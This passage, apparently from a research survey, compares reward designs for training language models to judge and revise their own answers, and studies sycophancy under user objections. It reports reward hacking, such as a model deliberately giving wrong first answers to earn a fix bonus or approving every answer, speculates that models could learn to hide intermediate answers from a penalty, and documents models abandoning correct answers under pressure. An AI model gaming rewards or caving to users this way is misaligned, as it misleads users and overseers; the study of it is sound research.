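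Rewarding only the last text in the episode, with full credit to everything before it, had the opposite effect and led the model to call every answer correct. An approved answer gets a reward of 1 if it is right, and a revised one gets 1 if the second answer is right. Calling an answer wrong therefore raises the expected reward only if the answer's chance of being right is below s/(s + b), where s is the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer and b is the chance that it breaks a correct one. With s = 0.2 and b = 0.3, that limit is 40%. As first answers improve, fewer fall below the limit, so the model gets less practice at revising.

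In a third variant, the first answer received no reward for being correct but shared the reward for an accurate verdict on it. The model could then get that reward by writing an arbitrary answer and correctly calling it wrong, which would make its judgments accurate but useless. Jiang and colleagues report that the model called nearly every answer wrong, but also that its recognition of wrong answers fell to zero. These findings contradict each other, so the exact failure is unclear.

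### A charge for every revision

SCR (Structured Reasoning), from Han and colleagues, trains a model on supervised examples and then with two stages of reinforcement learning. Each example ends after the critique if the model judges its answer correct there, and otherwise continues with a revision. The training loss skips the tokens of wrong first answers, so the model doesn't learn to imitate them.

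Stage I trains only the first answer and the critique. It gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 1 for an accurate verdict and 0.1 for the right format. Unlike in PAG, the total reward applies to the tokens of both texts, so the balance between the rewards matters. With Qwen2.5-3B, halving the reward for a correct answer cut the average over five mathematics tests from 26.0% to 13.1%, while halving the reward for the verdict raised it to 27.7%. A relatively large reward for judgment may have lowered accuracy so much because obviously wrong answers are easy to judge.

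Stage II trains the whole response and adds a reward for the revision. Han and colleagues rank the four kinds of revision from best to worst: a fix, an unsuccessful revision of a wrong answer, an unnecessary revision of a correct answer, and a break. The values they used are all negative. The table shows the sum of each value and the final-answer reward, without the format reward.

| Outcome | Revision reward | Total |
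|---|---|---|
| Correct answer approved | 0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong answer approved | 0 | 0 |
| Fix | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong answer revised, still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Correct answer revised, still correct | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Break | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The last two revisions have the same value despite the ranking, but breaking a correct answer also forfeits the final-answer reward. Fixing a wrong answer earns slightly less than getting it right the first time, so the reward doesn't encourage deliberate mistakes.

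The penalty for failed revisions can give the model a reason to approve an answer it has detected is wrong. Revising that answer has an expected reward of 0.9s − 0.3(1 − s), where s is the chance that the revision succeeds. This is positive only when s is above 25%, and below that the model gets more reward for approving the wrong answer. Stage II has no separate reward for an accurate verdict to prevent this, and the published tables report verdict accuracy only for the model before Stage II.

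The next table gives average accuracy over eight tests, five in mathematics and three in science or general knowledge. The baselines are GRPO applied directly and GRPO after fine-tuning on another model's long solutions.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Fine-tuning, then GRPO | SCR after examples | SCR after Stage I | Full SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 46.6% | 46.7% | 39.2% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
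| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.1% | 39.0% | 39.0% | 26.5% | 34.7% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.7% | 31.6% | 33.4% | 29.2% | 33.5% | 34.3% |

SCR beat plain GRPO by 1.4, 0.7 and 2.6 points. Its lead over the better of the two baselines was at most 1.3 points. These are final accuracies, so they don't show how much of the lead came from revision. Han and colleagues also found that training in stages beat a single stage with a final-answer reward, but the two setups differed in both reward and schedule.

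SCR's clearest practical benefit is shorter responses. On MATH, the smaller Qwen model's responses were nearly half as long as those of the usual baselines because the model stopped after approving an answer.

Stage I made the 7B model a better judge on MATH. The published figures imply that the share of wrong answers it flagged rose from about 28% to roughly 65%, while the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged stayed near 7%. On harder tests, it wrongly flagged more of its correct answers. Averaged over the mathematics tests, its recall, the share of correct answers it recognized, fell from 93% to 76%. The paper's claim that recall didn't suffer therefore holds for MATH but not for this average. False alarms do less harm on hard tests, where the model has few correct answers to break.

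### Checking an answer without solving the problem again

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model should check its work. Without guidance, models usually solve the problem again and compare the results. The team also collected checks that test the answer another way, such as by working backward from it. The table gives the results on MATH before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Hit rate, solving again | False alarms, solving again | Hit rate, other checks | False alarms, other checks |
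|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 12.7% | 78.2% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 67.4% | 9.8% | 70.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 56.7% | 8.8% | 68.0% | 17.2% |

Ma and colleagues chose the other checks because they were less biased toward approving answers. That choice suits a model that is often wrong. If s and b are both 0.5 and first-answer accuracy is 50%, then at the rates for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the other checks would raise accuracy by 12.7 points and solving again would raise it by 12.0. At a first-answer accuracy of 80%, the other checks would lower it by 0.1 points, while solving again would raise it by 2.2.

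Their model can alternate between solving and checking several times in one response. They compared two rewards. The first gives the whole response 1 if the last solution is correct and −1 if not. The second gives each solution 1 or −1 for its correctness and each check 1 or −1 for its accuracy. With the second reward, they compare each step only with steps that follow the same sequence of right and wrong results, so the baseline for a second solution accounts for whether the first solution was correct.

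Neither reward was clearly better. On average over seven mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 62.4% with the final-answer reward and 62.0% with separate rewards, Llama-3.1-8B scored 40.3% and 38.2%, and Qwen2-7B scored 44.1% and 44.2%. Both rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's fix rate and lowered its break rate. The final-answer reward destroyed the model's judgment in PAG's ablation but not here, perhaps because these models had first learned from examples how to check answers.

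The headline improvement on MATH, from 51.0% to 81.6%, came from fine-tuning on about 3,100 such examples, before any reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the same number of long solutions from another model reached 80.2%, so most of the improvement wasn't specific to checking and revising. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy from 81.6% to 84.4%.

### Surviving a false alarm

A model that mistakenly judges its correct answer to be wrong can still reach the same answer when it revises. Xiong and colleagues trained a model to do this. They told it that its correct answers were wrong, kept the attempts in which it still reached the right result, and added these to training examples of repaired mistakes and approved correct answers.

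They then used PPO with a final-answer reward. On 500 MATH problems, the resulting version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fixed 24 wrong answers and broke 2 correct ones, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 80.2%. A model trained to give a single answer reached 79.4%. The revising model's advantage over it was larger on two harder tests, at 3.9 points on OlympiadBench and 5.3 on Minerva Math.

PPO made the model more cautious. Its false-alarm rate on MATH fell from 7.0% to 1.4%, while its hit rate stayed just under 48%. On the harder tests, both rates fell. Jiang and colleagues saw a stronger form of this drift toward approving everything when they used a similar reward.

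Xiong and colleagues also tried a reward of 1.5 for fixing a wrong answer and 1 for any other correct final answer. After 150 training steps, 18.6% of the model's first answers on MATH were correct, compared with 77.6% of its final answers. The model had learned to give wrong first answers and then fix them, even though it had to judge its answers.

A separate experiment trained Llama-3-8B on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. In some pairs, both responses followed a false alarm, and the preferred one kept the correct result. On GSM8K, training on these pairs alone lowered b from 26.3% to 12.5% and raised final accuracy from 78.2% to 79.9%. On MATH, where the model got fewer than a quarter of its first answers right, the same training reduced fixes more than breaks and left accuracy unchanged. Adding pairs that favored successful repairs and accurate verdicts raised MATH accuracy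 from 27.9% to 29.9%.

*ReVISE* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) relies entirely on preferences of this kind. The model ends each answer with a marker to either stop or continue. Training first teaches it to prefer stopping after a correct answer and continuing after a wrong one, then to follow a wrong answer with the reference solution. No training examples show the model continuing after a correct answer and keeping it, so protecting correct answers depends on the model's decision to stop.

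On MATH, ReVISE raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B to 33.6%, compared with 30.8% for the best supervised method. Accuracy alone doesn't measure how many correct answers the model broke. Lee and colleagues also used the stop marker's probability as a measure of confidence to weight votes among several answers.

The table compares how the five methods train the judgment and lists their published or implied rates on MATH. The models differ, so the rates can't be used to rank the methods.

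| Method | What trains the judgment | Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAG | Separate reward for each verdict | Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4% | 5.8% |
| SCR, after Stage I | Reward shared by answer and verdict | Qwen2.5-7B | About 65% | 6.9% |
| S2R, before reinforcement learning | Examples of accurate checks | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.0% | 17.2% |
| Self-rewarding correction, after PPO | Examples, then final-answer reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.6% | 1.4% |
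| ReVISE | Preferences for stopping or continuing | Llama-3.1-8B | – | – |

A designer can also directly set the balance between keeping and rejecting steps. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) scores each step of a solution and resamples any step that scores below a threshold. Before reinforcement learning, the method chooses the threshold that gives a prescribed rejection rate, then keeps it fixed. Training therefore can't raise the reward by moving the threshold, though the scores can still shift.

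### Training only on failures

Another group of methods skips the judgment and trains revision only after a known failure. In the "try again" training of Liu and colleagues, a correct answer ends the episode, and later successes receive a smaller reward, which encourages the model to solve the problem early. This raised the success rate over five attempts by up to 14% compared with training on single answers.

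*ScRPO* (2025) collects a model's errors and trains the model to correct them. The paper measures self-correction by accuracy on this pool of errors, and the reward rose during training for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

The model never revises a correct answer in this training, so it cannot break one. A model that changes every answer gets the same reward as one that changes only wrong answers, provided they fix mistakes equally well. The measures of success also fail to detect broken answers. The pool of errors contains no correct answers, and Liu and colleagues count a problem as solved if any of the five attempts is right, even if a later one is wrong.

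That is enough when an external check, such as a program's test, has already detected the failure, but not after a neutral review prompt. A supervised training experiment by Xiong and colleagues gives a good indication of what happens after a neutral prompt. They trained models only on wrong answers followed by correct ones, then asked them to review all their answers. The table gives break rates calculated from the published shares. Llama-3-SFT is a Llama 3 model with extra training in mathematics.

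| Model and test | Untrained | Repairs only | Repairs and kept correct answers | Judges first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 23.5% | 8.7% | 5.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 32.1% | 30.7% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 36.2% | 34.5% | 32.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 35.9% | 27.4% | 22.9% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3-SFT, MATH | 26.0% | 31.9% | 22.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama-3-SFT, GSM8K | 19.8% | 20.9% | 12.2% | 2.1% |

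Training on repairs alone left break rates above 20% in five of the six comparisons and raised them in two. Kumar and colleagues' model trained on successful repairs similarly broke 35% of its correct answers. Reinforcement learning on failures could produce different results, but its reward doesn't discourage breaks either.

Adding correct answers to the training data lowered the break rate in every row, and judging first lowered it much further. Some breaks in the Llama rows are probably random, because those models ran at temperature 1. The prompt also helped the Llama models by instructing them not to change an answer they had approved.

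Models sometimes fixed fewer wrong answers when they judged first. On GSM8K, Llama-3-SFT fixed 34% of its wrong answers after training on repairs alone, but only 20% when it judged first. Judging first still led to much higher final accuracy, 79.2% compared with 67.4%, because about three quarters of the model's first answers were correct and it changed few of those to wrong ones.

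## Can the penalty be applied inside one chain of reasoning?

The penalty can be applied inside one chain of reasoning if the model states answers along the way, because training can then compare each one with the reference answer. A method called DASH rewards stretches of reasoning that lead to a correct answer and penalizes those that lead to a wrong one. In its main test, it raised average accuracy by 1.3 points over the best comparison method, although accuracy fell on one of the four benchmarks.

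Reasoning models can revise their answers without a review prompt. In the reasoning before their final response, they often state an answer, write something like "Wait, let me double-check", and then state another. A model can therefore replace a correct answer with a wrong one within a single response. A reward based only on the final answer gives that response the same score as one that never reached the correct answer.

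### How often reflection changes an answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that stated a possible answer, and human checkers accepted about 94% of its extractions. In over 90% of the steps from one stated answer to the next, the model either stayed correct or repeated the same wrong answer. Fixes usually made up less than 2% of these steps. In a pilot study for SCR, Han and colleagues found that checking and revising dominated the reasoning of four models, but over 90% of revisions also left correctness unchanged.

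These percentages understate the value of reflection, because many steps start from a correct answer and have nothing to fix. Comparing the accuracy of first and final answers is more informative. Dividing the gain in accuracy by the share of wrong first answers gives the lowest possible fix rate, which is the rate if revision broke no correct answers. The table shows five of Kang's models, averaged over the five benchmarks.

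| Model | First answer | Final answer | Lowest possible fix rate | Reasoning tokens after the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.5% | 64.4% | 7.5% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 18.6% | 29% |
| Magistral-Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 16.7% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 89.1% | 90.6% | 13.8% | 30% |

Some of the gain may come from errors in extracting the stated answers. Qwen3-8B rose from 92.2% to 97.4% on MATH-500, and misreading 6% of the stated answers could produce part of that difference. It gained only 0.4 points on the harder AIME 2024.

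In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found worse results when they examined only the checks that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ write after their initial answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five answers, all by changing the format, while QwQ fixed none and broke three. They then cut off 62 failed attempts at correction after the first wrong answer and prompted the model to look for the cause of the error and change its strategy. This fixed 43 of them. But they used the prompt only on answers they knew to be wrong, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers it would break. They also report that a newer model, MiniMax-M2, monitors its own reasoning more effectively.

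Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, measured breaks by checking a model's answer every 512 tokens, whether or not it had stated one. At each check, they copied the chain, ended the copy's reasoning and asked for an answer, while the original chain continued. They also ran four new continuations from each of 379 points where a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer. On average, 3.6% of the continuations ended wrong. All of these came from 31 points; at the other 348, all four continuations kept the correct answer. Across six small models, roughly 2% to 4% of chains had a correct answer early on and finished with a wrong one.

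This limits how much accuracy a model can gain by stopping at the right time. An ideal stopping rule with access to the correct answers raised accuracy by 1.8 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model (two of 110 chains) and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one (two of 80). Training could raise accuracy further if it also improved first answers or produced more fixes.

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) reported a much larger problem in *When More Thinking Hurts*. When they forced a 32-billion-parameter model to keep reasoning on 60 AIME problems, breaks outnumbered fixes beyond about 7,000 tokens. In one case, the model correctly counted 220 arrangements, decided that it had overcounted, and changed its answer to 198. They read 80 breaks and judged that in 54 the model had explicitly reconsidered and rejected the correct answer.

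But their counts don't fit together. They report 79 breaks and 24 fixes from 12,000 tokens onward, which should have lowered accuracy drastically on 60 problems, but it fell by less than one point. They also found that naturally longer responses were less accurate. Another explanation for this is that chains on easy problems tend to finish early, so those still running are mostly on hard ones. Zhou, Rong and Lin separated this effect from the effect of further reasoning for their smallest model. Accuracy among unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The chains that kept going improved by 8.5 points, but the average also dropped by 16.8 points because the chains that finished, which were more often correct, were no longer counted.

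### Has final-answer training taught correction?

Training on final answers seems to have improved first answers much more than later corrections. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, first-answer accuracy rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the increases were 4.6 and 0.3. The fix rate may still have risen slightly, since there were fewer wrong first answers to fix.

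Supervised training had a similar effect. Kang and colleagues cut reasoning chains after each of their first six stated answers and trained models on each version with the same total number of tokens. Models trained on chains with six answers had final accuracy about four points higher than models trained on chains with one, but only 0.3 points of that gain came from reflection. They also varied the share of training examples that contained a fix from 0% to 100%. After a wrong answer, the chance that the next stated answer was correct stayed between 5% and 6% for a Llama model and between 3.6% and 4.6% for a Qwen model.

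But these figures leave out mistakes that a model corrects before it states any answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, had models write the first 100 tokens of a solution, inserted an error and let them continue. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times the normal rate for overtime, and the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B corrected the rate to match the question. Inserting such errors lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on GSM8K from 96.4% to 89.3%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.4% to 43.1%.

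As in Tsui's tests, inserted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, especially when they contradict the question. But some of the improvement that Kang and colleagues attribute to better first answers could come from models correcting errors before they give that answer. Once a model has stated an answer, it mostly confirms it.

### Credit for each segment

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces DASH (Drift-Aware Advantage Shaping) to train how a model behaves after an answer appears in its reasoning. Ordinary group-relative training gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, the update penalizes the reasoning that led to the right answer along with the reasoning that abandoned it.

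DASH searches the response for stated answers, using patterns such as a boxed result or "the answer is", and compares each one with the reference answer. The response shows answer drift if an earlier answer was correct but the last one is wrong.

The stated answers also divide the response into segments. Let |A| be the size of the response's ordinary advantage, ignoring its sign. After the first stated answer, each segment gets credit according to the answer at its end:

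correct answer: +|A| × c^k

wrong answer: −|A| × w

Here c is a number below 1, and k counts the rewarded segments immediately before this one. The first segment to reach a correct answer gets full credit, and each following segment that confirms it gets less, down to a fixed minimum. A wrong answer resets the count. The weight w rises from 1 to 3 over a wrong segment, so the penalty grows the longer the model reasons toward a wrong answer.

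A separate rule applies to the reasoning before the first stated answer. This reasoning gets the standard advantage if the final answer is correct, a small positive credit if the response shows drift, and zero credit if no stated answer was correct.

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 6 or 15. There are 16 multiples of 6 and 6 multiples of 15, and 3 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 16 + 6 − 3 = 19. The table shows an invented response that states four answers, with |A| = 1 and c = 0.5.

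| Segment | Answer at its end | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 16 and 6 | 22, wrong | Slightly positive |
| Notices the overlap and subtracts 3 | 19, correct | +1 |
| Lists the numbers to check | 19, correct | +0.5 |
| Subtracts the overlap again | 16, wrong | −1, growing to −3 |

Ordinary training would usually penalize all four segments because the final answer is wrong. DASH reinforces the fix and penalizes the break. It also slightly rewards the first segment. Lee and colleagues justify this reward by saying that the opening reasoning in a drift response found the correct answer, but here the first segment produced a wrong one.

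The sign depends only on the answer at the end of the segment. DASH therefore penalizes breaking a correct answer in the same way as failing to fix a wrong one. Most transition rewards for two-answer training give these two cases different values.

Before calculating advantages, DASH also gives drift responses a partial reward:

reward for a wrong answer + δ × (1 − length after drift ÷ total length)

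If the model abandons the correct answer three quarters of the way through, it gets three quarters of the bonus δ. Its reward is still lower than the reward for a correct final answer. When every response in a group ends wrong, equal rewards would leave every segment's credit at zero. The partial bonus gives responses that once had the correct answer a higher reward than those that never did.

It could also encourage guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer can name several candidates and earn partial reward if one is correct. The penalties for the wrong segments discourage this, but whether they outweigh the partial reward depends on the settings.

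### Results of DASH

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, on 16,500 mathematics problems. They added DASH to ordinary GRPO and to Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the adjustments for response length and the spread of rewards. In the Dr. GRPO version, the penalty doesn't grow within a segment, and correct segments get half as much credit.

| Training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
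|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 55.1% | 60.5% | 46.1% | 55.65% |
| GRPO | 67.3% | 53.3% | 61.8% | 45.4% | 56.95% |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0% | 52.6% | 62.1% | 47.2% | 57.48% |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7% | 53.3% | 62.2% | 50.3% | 58.13% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 67.6% | 57.4% | 65.3% | 47.5% | 59.45% |

Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO raised average accuracy from 58.13% to 59.45%. About three quarters of that gain came from Minerva Math, where adding DASH to ordinary GRPO had lowered accuracy. On AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 50.3% to 47.5%, although the paper states in its conclusion that DASH had the best result there. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose by 3.1 points, so DASH was only about 0.2 points ahead on average across the two sets. Each set has only 30 problems, so each change amounts to about one problem.

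The model's reasoning changed more clearly than its accuracy. Its responses were the same length as those of a model trained with Dr. GRPO alone, but it abandoned its approach 41% less often and pointed out contradictions in its own work 13% more often. Lee and colleagues interpret the second change as better error detection. On AIME 2025, however, the model solved fewer problems even though it pointed out more contradictions.

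They repeated the comparison between GRPO with and without DASH on two other model families. DASH raised average accuracy from 58.9% to 60.4% for OLMo-3 7B and from 45.4% to 49.5% for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus. All three models did better with DASH than with ordinary GRPO, but these tests don't show whether GRPO with DASH would beat Dr. GRPO on the two larger models.

Lee and colleagues also removed parts of DASH one at a time from the GRPO version.

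| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 57.5% |
| No reduced credit for repeated confirmation | 56.8% |
| No separate rule for reasoning before the first answer | 56.7% |
| No growing penalty in wrong segments | 55.3% |
| No partial reward for drift | 54.6% |

Removing the partial reward reduced accuracy the most, leaving the model less accurate than before training. The loss of signal from all-wrong groups could explain part of this, but ordinary GRPO also gets no signal from those groups and reached 56.95%. Every reduced version scored below ordinary GRPO. Either the parts depend heavily on one another, or the full method's half-point advantage is within the variation between training runs.

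### Penalizing length

A simpler remedy for excessive reflection is to reward shorter responses. Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *REA-RL*, tested a common version in which a correct response earns

1 − (its length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length),

where the shortest and longest lengths come from the same group. If one correct response takes 1,000 tokens and another takes 4,000 because it finds and fixes a mistake, the first may earn the full bonus and the second nothing. The reward can't distinguish a useful correction from a fifth confirmation.

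In their experiments, the length reward alone substantially lowered accuracy. The original model checked its answer eight times on one GSM8K problem. After training, it wrote only 103 tokens of reasoning, checked nothing and made a mistake. The brevity bonus that Lee and colleagues tested also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, from 60.5% before training to 58.5%, although it helped on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

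Stopping all reflection has a downside too. When Kang and colleagues ended Qwen3-8B's reasoning at its first detected answer, the model used 30% fewer tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. When they allowed more reflection on problems that seemed likely to need it, accuracy fell by 2.9 points instead of 3.8, and the model used about 25% fewer tokens. Some of the accuracy loss may come from stopping at a line that was mistaken for an answer.

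Deng and colleagues target the excess more precisely. A second model finds the first correct answer in each response and cuts the reasoning there. The model in training then writes a final answer. Training on both the original and the shortened response effectively penalizes the tokens after the first correct answer. They discard the shortened version if shortening turns a correct final answer into a wrong one, or if both versions are wrong.

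They also penalize responses that contain unusually few words such as "wait", "check" and "but". Together, these changes shortened responses by 36% without lowering accuracy. The word count is a weak measure of reflection, though, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything.

### Rewarding the quality of reflection

A strong language model can also grade the reflection. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in RLERR (Reinforcement Learning with Effective Reflection Rewards). The judge scores each response from 0 to 10, based on whether the reflection is truthful, constructive, specific and thorough, and whether it adds information. A response that calls a correct step wrong, or approves a wrong one, scores at most 2. Finding and fixing an error earns 6 to 8, and a deeper check, such as verifying the result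 by another method, can earn 9 or 10.

Before reinforcement learning, the model was fine-tuned on its own critiques of its answers, using only critiques that ended with the correct result. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after fine-tuning and to 65.1% after RLERR. A smaller model peaked near 49% on AIME 2024 when training combined the judge's score with a final-answer reward, compared with 42% to 44% for either reward alone. The judge's score therefore seems to help, but works best alongside a direct check of the answer.

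Wang and colleagues counted fixes and breaks when the 7B model reviewed another model's answers to the 30 AIME 2024 problems. Seven of those answers were correct.

| Reviewing model | Fixes | Breaks | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| After fine-tuning on critiques | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| After RLERR | 9 | 1 | 15 |

The trained model fixed many more wrong answers without breaking more correct ones. But it scored 63.1% on AIME 2024 when it solved the problems itself and 50% when it reviewed the other model's work. Some of the fixes may reflect its greater ability to solve the problems, and the test doesn't show how well it judges its own answers.

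The scoring scale could also encourage deliberate mistakes, because visibly fixing a mistake may score higher than making none. Some bonuses for fixes had this effect in two-answer training. Wang and colleagues mention a different risk, that the model may become too cautious and try to correct valid steps.

### Answers the model doesn't state

A model could avoid much of the DASH penalty by not stating an answer until the end. The whole response would then count as reasoning before the first answer. It would get the standard advantage if the final answer were correct and no penalty if it were wrong, even if the model had found the correct answer and then rejected it. The wording of an intermediate answer could have the same effect, because the pattern search might miss an answer in a phrase like "that leaves 19, unless I counted some twice".

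Training could produce this habit without any intention to hide answers. The penalty makes responses that state a correct answer and then abandon it less likely, but it doesn't affect equally wrong responses that state no answer. The credit for correct segments and the partial reward for drift encourage the model to state answers, since it can earn them only by doing so. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the model's stated answers are correct.

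Lee and colleagues acknowledge that DASH needs answers it can extract, but neither their study nor the other studies of reflection described here tested whether training makes models state fewer of them. The forced answers that Zhou, Rong and Lin used could test this. If stated answers drifted less often after training but forced answers drifted as much as before, the model would have learned to state fewer answers without getting better at keeping correct ones.

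A forced answer can be wrong even when the model goes on to reach a correct one, so such a test would also need to track the final answers. At 90 points where the 1.5-billion-parameter model had a correct answer, Zhou, Rong and Lin inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. Only 32.2% of the answers forced immediately afterward were correct. When the model kept reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, almost the same as the 94.4% without the inserted sentence.

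## Do these rewards help when a user disputes a correct answer?

Training a model to revise its own answers doesn't seem to help it defend a correct one against an objection. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this with SCoRe and two related methods, and the trained models gave in to false arguments about as often as the untrained ones. Training on disputes works better, as long as some of the objections are right and others are wrong.

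### What an objection adds

Unlike a neutral review prompt, an objection tells the model that its answer is wrong, and it may also name another answer or argue for one. *FIGS* (2026) describes four levels of objection in SycEval, a 2025 benchmark. At the first level, the challenger only contradicts the answer. The next three levels add, in turn, a claim of expertise, a justification, and a made-up citation.

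Researchers call it sycophancy when a model goes along with a user at the expense of the truth. SycEval uses a broader measure that counts any change in correctness after an objection, calling breaks "regressive" sycophancy and fixes "progressive" sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses the same two terms but focuses on breaks. *FIGS* argues that accepting a valid correction shouldn't count as a failure, so a single sycophancy rate that includes fixes can make a model look worse than it is.

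A user's objection can be evidence that an answer is wrong. Suppose 80 of a model's 100 answers are correct, and users dispute 10% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They dispute 8 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so only 40% of the disputed answers are correct. In most experiments, however, the simulated user disputes every answer. An objection without reasons then gives the model no information about whether its answer is correct, and 80% of the disputed answers are still correct.

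### How often models give in

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested and suspected that human ratings were partly responsible. Raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's views and sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one, so training on such ratings can reward agreement.

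In their FlipFlop experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) gave ten models seven classification tasks and challenged every answer, for a total of 67,640 conversations. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Change in accuracy |
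|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Bison | 9.7% | 12.5% | −5.5 points |
| GPT-4 | 10.4% | 30.3% | −6.4 points |
| Claude 2 | 53.4% | 69.7% | −24.8 points |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.9% | 79.7% | −19.7 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 65.5% | 77.7% | −13.7 points |

All ten models changed wrong answers more often than correct ones, so they could partly distinguish between the two. But most started with more correct answers than wrong ones, and changing a wrong answer didn't always correct it, so revision could still lower accuracy.

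The wording of the user's objection made a large difference. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. When the user made the second objection and also claimed a doctorate in linguistics, accuracy fell by 17.9 points, so open disagreement seems to have mattered more than the credential.

Small models still often give in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) challenged Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on trivia questions in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*. The models broke 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers, respectively, and fixed only about 13% of their wrong ones. At those rates, objections lower accuracy for any model that gets more than about a quarter of its first answers right. Grading by searching for the correct answer's text understated the break rate by 18 to 24 percentage points.

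In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) found that the result can depend on how much the model may write before it answers again. Lee told four open models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after they answered multiple-choice questions from ARC and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Model and test | Reply limit | Break rate | Fix rate | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
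| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 tokens | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, MMLU | 1,024 tokens | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo-2-7B, ARC | 1,024 tokens | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 points |

With longer replies, the Qwen models fixed many more wrong answers, while their break rates changed much less. The objection may not have caused the improvement, though. The models had to give their first answer as a single letter, so the reply was their first chance to reason about the question. Lee didn't test a neutral request to reconsider, which might have produced the same gain.

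Models give in more when the user proposes a specific wrong answer. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, had a simulated user do this on four datasets. On average, Llama-3.1-8B changed 70.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones, Gemma-3-4B 49.9% and Qwen3-8B 17.1%.

Larger commercial models also give in, but fewer figures separate correct first answers from incorrect ones. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5, acting as tutors, gave in to students' pressure 14.1% of the time overall. That figure doesn't separate breaks from other kinds of sycophancy. It may also be too low, because people found 10 sycophantic responses among 98 they checked that both automated judges had passed.

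The habit of abandoning correct answers when a user objects seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Before that training, models mostly kept their answers after an objection without reasons. Every later version abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from, even among answers held equally firmly. When the objection named another answer, most later versions gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. This looks more like compliance than a reassessment of a doubtful answer.

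### Why one-sided training fails

A model can get the highest reward without working out who is right if every objection in training disputes a correct answer, because it can never change its answer. The same is true if every objection is justified and supplies the right answer, because the model can accept them all.

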